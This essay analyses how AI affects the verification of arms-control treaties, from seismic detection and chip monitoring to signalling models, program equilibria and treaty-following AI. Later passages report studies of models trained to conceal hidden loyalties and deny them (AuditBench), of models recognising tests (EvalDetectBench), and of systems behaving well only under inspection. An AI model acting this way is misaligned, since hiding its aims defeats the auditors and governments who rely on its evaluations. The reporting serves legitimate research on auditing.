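Sealed declarations depend on hash functions, which can fail in two ways. B might find a second declaration that matches the published string, or A might work out what the original said. Philippe, Glaser and Felten propose combining several functions and resealing the declaration if one begins to look weak. Perry and Zhukov place an American and a Russian hash side by side, so that B would have to defeat both to change an entry. But this does not give secrecy the same protection, because A would need to recover the data from only one of the hashes. States would need to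 combine the hashes more carefully to prevent both kinds of failure.

The zero-knowledge proofs in the passport system have a different weakness. B could forge them with a large quantum computer or with a copy of the secret random numbers used to set up the system. The states could reduce the second risk by generating those numbers together. Even if forgery became possible, the old proofs would still reveal no secrets, so the main task would be to replace the system before then.

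Replacing a treaty's cryptography requires warning and agreement. Experts spent many years expecting SHA-1, an older hash function, to fail before anyone broke it in practice. AI might leave much less time between the first sign of weakness and a complete break. The state that benefits from the weakness would also have a reason to delay replacing it. A treaty could reduce both problems by fixing replacement dates in advance, while neither side knows which of them a future weakness would favour.

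## Whether AI favours those who search or those who hide

Cryptography cannot reveal a weapons site that B has left off its list, so A still has to find it. The optimists' first premise is that AI will make searching easy enough for A to do this in time. AI can already sort through more satellite images, seismic records and shipping data than human analysts can. But B can also use AI to design smaller plants, manage with fewer specialists and disguise the evidence.

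### How well AI detectors work

Nuclear test monitoring offers some of the clearest measurements. Monitors have to tell underground explosions from earthquakes, since both shake the ground. Kharita, Denolle and Hutko (2025), in *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination*, trained neural networks to sort signals from the Pacific Northwest into earthquakes, explosions, surface events and noise. The best networks were right more than 92 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for the best older method. *Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification* (2025) sorted events into seven types, including nuclear explosions, with 93.5 per cent accuracy.

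Progress also comes from methods other than AI. Scientists in Australia and at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, distinguished explosions from earthquakes using a statistical model of how each deforms rock. According to The Debrief, this raised the share of correct classifications from 82 to 99 per cent.

All these scores come from events that nobody was trying to hide. Another Los Alamos team, led by Joshua Carmichael, took recordings of explosions in Nevada, scaled them down to imitate smaller ones and added them to earthquake signals. The Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025) reports that a sensitive detector found a 1.7-ton buried explosion 97 per cent of the time when there was no earthquake, but only 37 per cent of the time when one struck within 100 seconds and about 250 kilometres.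 A state can't schedule an earthquake, though it could test during a swarm of small ones. It would still risk leaking radioactive particles that other instruments could pick up.

AI has made less progress with satellite images. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes promising early systems that combine AI with heat-sensing satellites, but says that finding nuclear sites automatically remains difficult because states deliberately obscure the signs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, is starting to use AI to spot anomalies in its surveillance video, but this mostly helps inspectors who already have access.

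### The tremors of June 2020

In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. An American official put the seismic magnitude at about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that he attributed the weak signal to decoupling, which means setting off the device inside a large underground chamber so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock.

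The CTBTO (2026), which monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, confirmed that its stations had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. Its network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far smaller, and the CTBTO could not determine their cause from the station data alone. CSIS, a Washington research institute, found no sign of a test in its *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

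A network of more than 300 monitoring stations therefore did not resolve the accusation. The treaty provides further ways to investigate disputed events, but it is not in force because nine of the states that must ratify it have not done so. Better AI might extract more from the recordings, but two faint signals may not contain enough information to settle the accusation.

### One violation among 10,000 sites

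Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose B has 10,000 buildings that could hold a missile factory, and one of them does. A's AI scans them all every month. It flags the real factory 99 per cent of the time and flags any innocent building 0.1 per cent of the time. That gives about ten false alarms a month and, almost always, one true one. The chance that a flagged building is the factory is

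0.99 / (0.99 + 9,999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%

Detecting every violation would barely change this figure, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would raise it to about 50 per cent. The optimists should therefore care more about reducing AI's false alarms than about how many violations it can catch.

If A wants to be 95 per cent sure before it accuses B, it needs follow-up evidence that is about 190 times as likely to turn up at the factory as at an innocent building. An inspection would just meet this standard if it correctly identified a real factory 95 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged an innocent building 0.5 per cent of the time.

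Scanning the same building again next month may not be enough to confirm an alarm, because the detector can repeat its mistake. A dairy with an unusual cooling system will look just as odd the second time. A second alarm would make A 99 per cent sure only if the detector's mistakes were independent. The follow-up therefore has to use a different kind of evidence, as nuclear inspectors do when they wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that this sampling can reveal undeclared nuclear activity.

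A would also have to visit about 120 innocent buildings a year, and Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies to every visit. Baker and colleagues suggest handling ambiguous findings under an AI treaty in steps, an approach that would suit other treaties too. A would first ask for an explanation, then investigate narrowly, and only then demand more intrusive access or a temporary shutdown. This spares B some visits, but it gives a guilty B time to remove the evidence.

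### What the hiding side can do

B can try to change every number in the example. If it put up 100 harmless decoys that each set off the detector half the time, A would get another 50 false alarms a month, and the chance that a flagged building was the factory would fall below 2 per cent. B could also split the factory into workshops that each look ordinary, or move it underground. Allison and Herzog expect 3D printing and computer-controlled machine tools to reduce the need for conspicuous plants, and they expect AI to replace some of the expertise a weapons programme has to recruit.

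B could also manipulate the data A collects, for example by replaying old footage to a surveillance camera or painting a roof in a pattern that makes an image classifier mislabel it. A can protect data from its own satellites much more easily than data from sensors on B's territory. It can also compare several kinds of sensor, so that B has to fool all of them consistently.

To explore who might win this race, Allison and Herzog give concealment and detection a score each. Concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50, because they think detectors probably lead today. After *t* years the concealment score is

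*P*(*t*) = 120 / (1 + 5*e*<sup>−*gt*</sup>)

where *g* is larger the faster AI improves. Detection rises in steps, to 59 within a decade on past trends or to 82 with a large early investment programme. They assume one secret attempt to build a bomb every 20 years on average, and calculate how many attempts would escape detection in a decade.

| Doubling time of technology that helps hiders | Undetected attempts, usual detector upgrades | Undetected attempts, large early programme |
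|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

If more states try once they see that hiding has become easy, the figures in the bottom row rise to 1.44 and 0.90.

These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. In the model, faster AI improves only concealment, which can reach 120 while detection stops at 82, so hiders eventually win at any speed. Even in the top row, the model's formula has concealment overtaking the improved detectors after about 10.3 years, just after the simulated decade ends. Allison and Herzog justify the difference by arguing that commercial demand drives the technologies that help hiders, while governments tend to improve detection only after a crisis. That is a fair description of the past, but an agency that adopted new AI as quickly as companies do would break the pattern. They present the model as an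 aid to thinking about policy, and its most useful result is that when concealment is improving fast, introducing a better detector two years earlier reduces the risk more than making it twice as good.

### Why some technologies resist control

Better detectors help only if military and civilian uses of a technology look different. How easily an observer can tell them apart depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they could convert a civilian version to military use. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe sort technologies into four groups by how easily observers can distinguish these uses and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

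| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Fewest obstacles; long-range missiles since 1970 | Inspections reveal too much, but spies and satellites may be enough; warships |
| **They look alike** | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them; nuclear plants | The "dead zone", where states need inspections they cannot accept; drones, cyber weapons |

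Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because the difference between a military system and a civilian one may lie deep in its code, and an inspector who could read that code might learn about many other weapons and products. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what they possess. A state could see that its rival had launched a cyberattack without inspecting the rival's software, but it could respond only after the damage. This would not reassure a state that feared losing everything in the first attack.

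Their verdict on AI is a forecast, since AI was not among the 24 technologies they tested. It is strongest for finished software, which B can copy onto almost any computer. Training the most advanced systems still takes thousands of specialised chips from a small number of suppliers, so most proposals for an AI treaty try to monitor chips. As with a nuclear plant, A can find a large data centre but cannot see from outside what it is for.

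Despite this resemblance, AI is harder to inspect than uranium. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, note that inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched, but computations leave no physical trace on a chip. Inspectors can also estimate how long a state would need to make enough uranium for a bomb, and schedule their visits accordingly. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for a dangerous AI system. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add that methods for reading a system's internal workings are not yet mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept.

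### Six ways to check an AI treaty

Baker and colleagues break the problem into four claims that A would have to verify:

1. B's declared computing work is what B says it is.
2. That work follows the treaty's rules.
3. B's known data centres are doing no other large jobs.
4. B has no large hidden data centres.

B needs to get away with only one kind of violation, so the system is about as good as its weakest part. If A had a 95 per cent chance of catching a breach of each of the first three claims but a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, B would build one, and A's overall chance of catching B would be 30 per cent. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four claims.

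| Layer | What it could catch | How B might evade it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Work that does not match the chip's own signed records | Exploit design flaws or tamper with the chip | Some features exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Encrypt it, or use links the tap cannot see | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
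| Power meters and other sensors, with spot checks | Unexplained power use, or results nobody can reproduce | Stay within the margin of error, or fake data that passes the spot checks | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that staff know and report | Use a small, loyal team | Could start soon; effectiveness uncertain |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Coach staff to lie | Could start soon; effectiveness uncertain |
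| National intelligence | Any of the four kinds of violation | Counter-intelligence | Already in use; effectiveness uncertain |

The first layer would give A the clearest view because it would record what each chip did, but it is also the hardest to repair. Security researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's protective hardware in 2024, and engineers often cannot fix such flaws after manufacture. Baker's team estimate that replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate taps and sensors avoid much of this problem, since the two states could fit them to existing machines. But sensors measure the chips only from outside, so a small violation could fall within the margin of error.

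The three layers that rely on people are stronger when B needs more people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. If each of them independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94 per cent. With 20 people, it would be 18 per cent. A government could make these chances much lower by threatening their families. As AI takes over more of the engineering, B will also need fewer people who might report a violation.

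Hidden data centres may be the weakest point in verification. Satellites could miss one underground, under water or inside a building that looks like something else. But building it could still expose the state responsible. For instance, only a few companies have experience with underwater data centres, and someone at one of them might reveal the project.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for buildings. Inspectors could start almost immediately by counting chips and installing cameras. Later, chips could prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. But if B extracted a chip's secret key, it could leave a small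 device at the declared address to answer for a chip that was elsewhere. A would also have to track down millions of chips that companies sold before monitoring began.

To prevent secret training, Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast links inside it but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text a finished AI system produces, but not the much larger flow of data chips exchange when training a big model together. Existing technology would need only minor changes, and inspectors would never have to see B's code. The main threat to this approach is progress in distributed training, which lets scattered groups of chips work together over slower links.

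Scher and Thiergart also discuss how to confirm that the model A tests is the one B really uses. Confidential computing could help, but tests of what a model might do are still unreliable. They consider having an AI system trusted by both states run the tests. Most of their methods need years of development, though they think more physical access could often make up for missing technology. B would then have to accept more of the intrusion that makes arms control rare.

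### When a violation needs fewer chips

Chips improve, and researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10,000 chips to train today, the treaty monitors every group of more than 1,000, and the number needed falls by two thirds each year. By the third year, B could train the system with too few chips to be monitored, and after five years it would need about 41.

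The states could lower the treaty's limit, but then A would have many more places to check. If the number of sites rose from 10,000 to a million, the detector in the earlier example would produce 1,000 false alarms a month, and only one flagged site in a thousand would be a real violation. A would also be inspecting ordinary businesses and universities.

Baker and colleagues conclude that monitoring probably cannot hold back any particular AI capability indefinitely. They would use it to watch the most advanced systems so that governments could understand new dangers and prepare defences before the technology spread. Limits on chip manufacturing could buy more time, at a high cost. Daley adds that some systems become more capable when they use more computing to answer each question, which requires no new training run. Chip monitoring could therefore support the early years of an agreement,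 but something would have to replace that monitoring in a peace meant to last for centuries.

### Three inspections or seven

No detector can determine how much doubt a government should accept. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over whether a nuclear test ban should allow three inspections a year or seven. Seismologists could estimate how often they would be unable to tell a small test from an earthquake, but not how many unexplained tremors a country could safely leave uninspected.

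The example of 10,000 buildings shows why neither number was right in all circumstances. Suppose the treaty allows A to visit one randomly chosen flagged building in each of three months a year, and the real factory is always among those flagged. A would have about a 25 per cent chance of finding it within a year and a 76 per cent chance within five years. With seven visits a year, the chances would be 48 and 96 per cent. Three visits a year might be enough if B needed a decade to build a useful number of missiles, but if B needed only a year, A would probably miss the factory even with seven.

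Some of the politicians arguing over a test ban also had reasons to exaggerate or play down the doubt. Decoupling was a real technique, but its value to a cheat depended on the rock, the size of the chamber and whether any radioactive gas escaped. According to Daley, opponents of a ban assumed that these would all favour the cheat, and treated any remaining possibility of undetected cheating as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters stressed how difficult the deception would be and what would happen if it failed.

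Daley expects the same argument over AI, about how large a secret training run A must be able to detect, and how soon. An alarm is too late if B has already trained and copied the model. Daley suggests that rivals start testing detectors together before they negotiate, as an international group of seismologists did for two decades before the test ban treaty of 1996. Joint tests could establish how often a method fails and make it harder for either side to invent new technical objections. The two governments would still have to agree on how many failures to accept, and AI is changing too quickly for them to spend twenty years on the tests.

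## Verifying weapons and verifying intentions

Even with a perfect detector, state A would learn only what its rival, state B, owns. If inspectors count fifty missiles in B today, they can return next year and count again. But A also wants to know what B's government will do with its power in twenty years. The people who will decide that may still be at school, and they will face circumstances nobody in B's present government can foresee.

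In *Structural Realism in a more complex world*, the political scientist Charles Glaser (2003) called the West's relations with Russia promising but still in transition. He thought it was not hard to imagine a stronger Russia competing with the West again in two decades. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine nineteen years later. An exact count of Russian warheads in 2003 would not have helped anyone predict the invasion.

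### Can great powers know each other's intentions?

Sebastian Rosato, another political scientist, argues that great powers can never be confident that their rivals have peaceful intentions. By intentions, he means plans about threatening or using force. In International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), he points out that even in a democracy, only a handful of people know these plans, and they can lie about them.

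Rosato thinks indirect evidence is little better. Great powers rarely cut their arms deeply, because doing so could leave them vulnerable. Buying defensive weapons proves little if governments cannot agree which weapons are defensive, and nor does joining an international institution if it cannot hold powerful members to its rules. Even knowing a state's goals may not reveal its plans, since a state that only wants to be safe may try to destroy its rival. In the border province example, B attacks for roughly this reason.

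In a later book, Rosato examines relationships that supposedly rested on trust, including those between France and Germany in the early interwar years and between the superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He finds that the two sides still mistrusted each other and competed for advantage.

Charles Glaser and the political scientist Andrew Kydd were among the scholars who replied to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). Both had already developed theories of how states learn about each other's motives. In GW Research (2011), a university magazine, Glaser divides states into those that want only security and "greedy" ones that want to change the status quo. A government is usually unsure which kind it faces, but it has some idea. For example, the United States worries much more about a nuclear-armed Iran than about Britain's existing nuclear weapons. A state can give a rival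 more evidence of its motives by matching the rival's restraint, which suggests that the state was arming out of fear, not greed.

A does not need certainty, though Rosato may be right that certainty is impossible. In the missile example based on Jervis's Stag Hunt, A does better to hold back once it is more than two-thirds sure that B will too. The question is therefore whether restraint can raise A's confidence above that threshold.

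### A signal that separates peaceful states from aggressive ones

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that states can reassure each other if peaceful ones will take greater risks for cooperation than aggressive ones. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a two-round version of his model. Suppose A and B first decide whether to station more tanks on their border, and later whether to build the missile. Each knows its own aims but sees only a one-in-three chance that the other is peaceful.

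In the missile round, a peaceful state gets 2 if neither state builds, 1 if it builds alone, 0 if both build and −1 if only the other builds. An aggressive state has the same payoffs, except that it gets 2 for building alone and 1 if neither builds. The tank round uses these payoffs multiplied by how much the tanks matter compared with the missile.

Suppose peaceful states hold back in the first round and then trust any rival that did the same, while aggressive states arm. The table shows the total a state can expect from each first move if its rival behaves this way.

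| Importance of the tanks (missile = 1) | Peaceful state holds back | Peaceful state arms | Aggressive state holds back | Aggressive state arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

When the tanks matter as much as the missile, only a peaceful state gains by holding back, so restraint reveals its aims. Bayes' rule gives A's new estimate that B is peaceful after B has held back:

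(1/3 × *h*<sub>P</sub>) / (1/3 × *h*<sub>P</sub> + 2/3 × *h*<sub>A</sub>)

Here *h*<sub>P</sub> and *h*<sub>A</sub> are the chances that a peaceful and an aggressive state would hold back. If they are 1 and 0, A's estimate rises from one third to certainty. If they are 0.8 and 0.2, it rises to two thirds.

When the tanks matter little, an aggressive state does better by pretending to be peaceful. It gives up a small advantage now for a chance to build the missile alone later. If half of aggressive states do this and all peaceful ones hold back, A's estimate that its rival is peaceful rises only from one third to one half. If all aggressive states do it, the estimate stays at one third and A learns nothing. When the tanks matter three times as much as the missile, even a peaceful state will not risk holding back.

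In Kydd's model, however little two states trust each other, there is always a range of stakes at which restraint shows whether a state is peaceful. With these payoffs, the range runs from about 0.67 to 2. But if each side saw only a one-in-ten chance that the other was peaceful, the range would shrink to between 0.2 and 0.25. Two very suspicious governments would have to set the stakes of their first step more precisely than real negotiations usually allow.

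Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, mostly students, who played for small sums. When the first round mattered a fifth as much as the second, peaceful players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves. When it mattered twice as much, they made nearly 85 per cent, so restraint became a better sign of peaceful intentions as it became riskier. But when players began with a one-in-three chance of facing a peaceful partner, 60 to 80 per cent of peaceful pairs still failed to cooperate in the second round, even at moderate stakes. Students may behave differently from governments, but these players knew the exact odds and payoffs, which no government does.

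Restraint by a rising state is especially hard to interpret. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that such a state has good reason to cooperate for now, whatever it wants, because an early challenge could provoke opposition and slow its rise. In the early 2000s, for example, cooperating with the United States helped China's economy keep growing. China had this reason to cooperate whether or not it planned to challenge the American-led order later, so Americans could learn little about its intentions from its behaviour. The problem would be worse with a state on the verge of overwhelming power. Restraint can also endanger peaceful states, since a country that disarms to reassure one neighbour may become vulnerable to another.

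### Intentions that do not exist yet

In 1925 Germany signed the Locarno treaties, which confirmed its western borders and kept its troops out of the Rhineland. If the French had been able to read every German minister's mind that year, they would have learned that the foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, still hoped to change Germany's eastern border. But this would not have revealed that Germany would send troops into the Rhineland in March 1936, because no minister planned it. Hitler's aims were already in print, but his party won only 2.6 per cent of the vote in 1928, and he did not become chancellor until 1933.

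Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this the "type shift" problem. A state's aims can change when new leaders take over or when power changes the existing ones, but standard signalling models assume that aims stay the same. Suppose A knew for certain that B's government was peaceful, but there was a 3 per cent chance each year that an aggressive one would replace it. The chance of twenty peaceful years would be only about 54 per cent. Patell and Guest suggest that regular diplomacy could help by providing fresh evidence, though assurances are easy to fake and so count for little when the stakes are this high.

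### Reading leaders and reading machines

If AI could reliably tell when a leader was lying, it would help A learn B's present intentions. National leaders might rely on it heavily. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examines how American and British governments judged Soviet and Nazi intentions. Leaders tended to trust their personal impressions of the other side, while intelligence agencies relied more on weapons counts.

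But few leaders would agree to take the test. A leader who had to answer every question truthfully would reveal how much the country would concede to avoid a war, and the rival could then demand exactly that. The two states could limit the test to a single question, such as whether B was planning an attack. An honest "no" would still not rule out an attack by B's next leader, or by the same leader after a crisis.

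AI could also search a government's records for signs of its plans. But Rosato notes that scholars who have both archives and hindsight still disagree about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or domination. The government would also choose which records to hand over.

If B acted through AI systems, it could offer better evidence of its intentions by letting A read the systems' instructions and training data, then run copies of them through thousands of imagined crises, including some set after a change of government. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their AI systems to behave. A can't inspect the aims B's leaders will have in twenty years, but it could inspect the aims of an AI system that B would keep unchanged until then. Getting a later government to keep that system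 is a separate problem.

Current methods are not good enough to verify an AI's intentions. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and not to admit them when asked. They had an AI investigator examine each model and make ten guesses. Using ordinary conversation, it found the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. With the best tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, it succeeded in 58 per cent. The tool gave little of this advantage on the models that were hardest to audit.

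Tools that examine a model's internal workings did worse than the best prompting tools, which is discouraging for MacAskill's proposal, since it relies on understanding those workings. The investigator was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better. But the investigator also knew there was something to find, whereas A would not know whether B had hidden anything.

Models can also often tell when someone is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and others from real use. Given one randomly chosen record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

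This study measured whether models can recognise a test, not whether they act differently when they do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Some AI systems may behave well under inspection and differently afterwards, so good test results cannot establish what they will do in a war. A government deciding whether to disarm would have at least as much reason for caution as that evaluator.

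Even a perfect test would cover only the copy that A inspected. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's internal numbers can cheaply retrain it to do what it previously refused to do. A would also need to know that B had not changed the model since the inspection, that B had no other capable systems, and that the model would not help B build a less restrained successor.

### When limits on weapons make intentions matter less

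A might not need to know what B wants if B lacks the means to attack. For example, the Americans could accept the 1987 missile treaty despite their doubts about the new Soviet leaders. If a hostile leader had taken over in Moscow, the Soviet Union would have had to rebuild the banned missiles before using them, giving the Americans the warning time that Jervis valued in inspections. Vaynman notes that more intrusive monitoring is likely to help states detect violations sooner and more often, giving them more time to respond.

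This works as long as B takes longer to rearm than A takes to notice, choose a response and carry it out. Suppose B needs 24 months to build a useful number of missiles. A needs 3 months to detect the work, 3 to decide on a response and 12 to build a defence. A is ready after 18 months, 6 months before B, whatever B intended.

If AI halves the time each side needs to build things, B needs 12 months. A also needs 12 months (3 to detect the work, 3 to decide and 6 to build), so it has no time to spare. If AI cuts building times to a quarter of the original, B needs 6 months and A needs 9. A is now too late, even though AI has helped both sides equally, because detecting and deciding still take 3 months each. Better detectors could shorten detection, but the decision is harder to speed up because A's leaders have to agree that B has cheated and that the response is worth the risk.

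Slow rearmament gives rivals time to act, but it does not ensure that they will. Hitler announced conscription in March 1935, more than four years before Germany invaded Poland. France and Britain knew that Germany was rearming but did not stop it.

Limits on weapons also do little to reduce the threat from the weapons that states keep. A country with a thousand nuclear warheads ready to launch does not have to rearm before it attacks, so its intentions matter however well inspectors count the warheads. AI-run forces could pose a similar problem. If B has 100,000 armed drones whose software stops them from crossing the border, a software update may be enough to remove that restriction. A could be ready in time only if the treaty also limited the number of drones, or if B could not make the update in secret.

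## Promises enforced by machines

B's promise not to change its drones' software gives A little assurance, because a later government might gain by changing it. Several researchers have looked for ways to have a machine enforce a promise even after its owner changes its mind. The simplest version is a game between two computer programs.

### Programs that read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma version of the missile decision, building alone is worth 5 to a state, mutual restraint 4, mutual building 2, and going without while the other builds 0. If the states choose once, both build. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz asked what would happen if each player handed the choice to a program that could read the other player's program before acting. Suppose A and B both submit this one:

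*If the other program's text is identical to mine, hold back. Otherwise, build.*

The texts match, so both programs hold back and each state gets 4. If A submits anything else, B's program builds and A gets 2 at best. B is in the same position, so neither can gain by changing its program alone. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. It doesn't need later rounds to punish cheating, because each side's restraint already depends on the other's.

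It is also very brittle. If A's programmers add a space, or write the same rule in another language, the texts no longer match and both programs build.

FairBot, a program described in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), avoids this by checking what the other program will do instead of how its text looks. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will hold back against it. If it finds one, it holds back, and otherwise it builds. Given enough time to search, two FairBots written by different teams will both hold back, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs hold back". If it were provable, each program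 would find the proof and hold back, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both programs hold back.

A program could also run a copy of its opponent to see what the opponent will do. But if A's program runs B's, which runs A's again, neither ever finishes. In 2018 Caspar Oesterheld proposed one solution, in which each program holds back without running the simulation in a small share of cases, say 5 per cent, and otherwise copies whatever the simulated opponent does. If both states use such a program, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average. The last program holds back, and all the others copy it. A state that always builds averages only 2.15 against this program, compared with 4 for holding back.

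The bargain may still be unfair, because programs of this kind can support any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could get on its own. For instance, A's program might build 40 per cent of the time while B's always holds back. A would average 4.4 and B 2.4, and B would still accept because refusing would leave it with 2.

### Language models as players

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can play such games. They first showed models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84 per cent when random strings replaced all the names in the code.

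They then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play each other. Each match had ten stages, and both players wrote a new program for each stage after reading the opponent's last one. They told some players only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Deception brought little advantage, and the honest players lost only moderately to those that tried to exploit them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which successful types became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-honest population and an all-deceptive one were both stable. In a harder game about collecting coins on a grid, the pure score-maximisers always took over.

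The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage, then relied more on how the opponent had behaved. That is sensible in a repeated game but of little use to a state that fears a single surprise attack. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones would probably read code better. But the programs were short scripts that anyone could inspect. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, doubts that advanced AI systems will be able to read each other this way, because training may leave them as opaque as human brains. Scientists have mapped all 302 nerve cells of a tiny worm and still mostly do not understand how they work together. Two states might do better to put the promise in a short, readable program that controls a larger system from outside.

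### Machines that refuse an order

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, distinguish "soft" commitment devices, which make breaking a promise more costly, from "hard" ones, which remove the option. Treaty-following AI is meant to be a hard device. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose that states use AI agents that obey their government except when an order would break a particular treaty. If B's government told such an agent to send guidance units to a new factory, the agent would:

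1. notice that the factory might be making banned missiles;
2. find the relevant article and work out the plausible readings of it;
3. consult related agreements or a tribunal's rulings if the text was unclear;
4. estimate the chance that the shipment would be a breach;
5. refuse if that chance was higher than the treaty allowed.

Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that ordinary AI agents could make treaties less credible than they are now. An agent built to serve B's interests but not to follow the law might break a treaty without orders because it expected B to benefit. A could not tell this from a breach B had ordered. Such agents would also be less likely than human officials to leak news of a breach, and would have no careers to protect. States may therefore need something like treaty-following AI just to keep their promises as believable as they are today.

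In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose building the refusal into the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* explains that a tamper-proof enclosure would hold an AI chip and a second processor, which would monitor every instruction and data transfer. The second processor could prove what the chip had done without revealing the data. It could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run at an agreed size or encrypting a model so that only certain devices could run it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) lists possible uses that include guaranteeing national sovereignty and a balance of power.

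If any change to the rules required digital signatures from both A and B, a new government in B could not relax them alone. But it could still use any unenclosed chips that inspectors had missed. The design was still a concept in 2025, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take several years to develop.

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes a later attack extremely difficult or impossible. They are writing about a United States with an overwhelming lead in AI, but other rivals could use the idea too. A state could ensure that its AI systems lacked the abilities an attack would require, or that they would refuse to use those abilities. It could also build weapons that can fire only in response to aggression, which Drexler called "active shields" in 1987.

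An active shield has to detect whether an attack has happened. Its owner might want to fake an attack to unlock the weapon, and an enemy might want to conceal one to keep it locked. In negotiations, each side would therefore have a reason to push for a test it secretly knew how to fool. A missile that disables itself when it crosses a border offers a narrower but more reliable guarantee, because it only has to detect its own location. Either kind of weapon would reassure A only if it made up most of B's arsenal.

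### Putting something valuable at risk

Escrow is a soft device. A third party holds something valuable that belongs to B, and B loses it if it breaks the agreement. Suppose cheating is worth 100 to B if A misses it and nothing if A catches it. If A catches 80 per cent of attempts, B can expect to gain 20 by cheating and to lose 80 per cent of its stake. A stake of 25 is therefore just enough to deter it. If cheating pays *G* when it succeeds and the chance of detection is *d*, the smallest stake that works is

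*G*(1 − *d*)/*d*

This assumes that A can undo the gain once it notices. But B might keep the gain after a successful surprise attack, in which case the smallest stake would be *G*/*d*.

| Chance of detection | Smallest stake if detection cancels the gain | Smallest stake if B keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 | 125 |
| 50% | 100 | 200 |
| 20% | 400 | 500 |

Patell and Guest's model leaves out the chance of escaping detection and requires a stake at least as large as the gain, which may be more than any government would hand over. The gain may also grow. If AI made everything B could win ten times as valuable, the stake would have to rise from 25 to 250.

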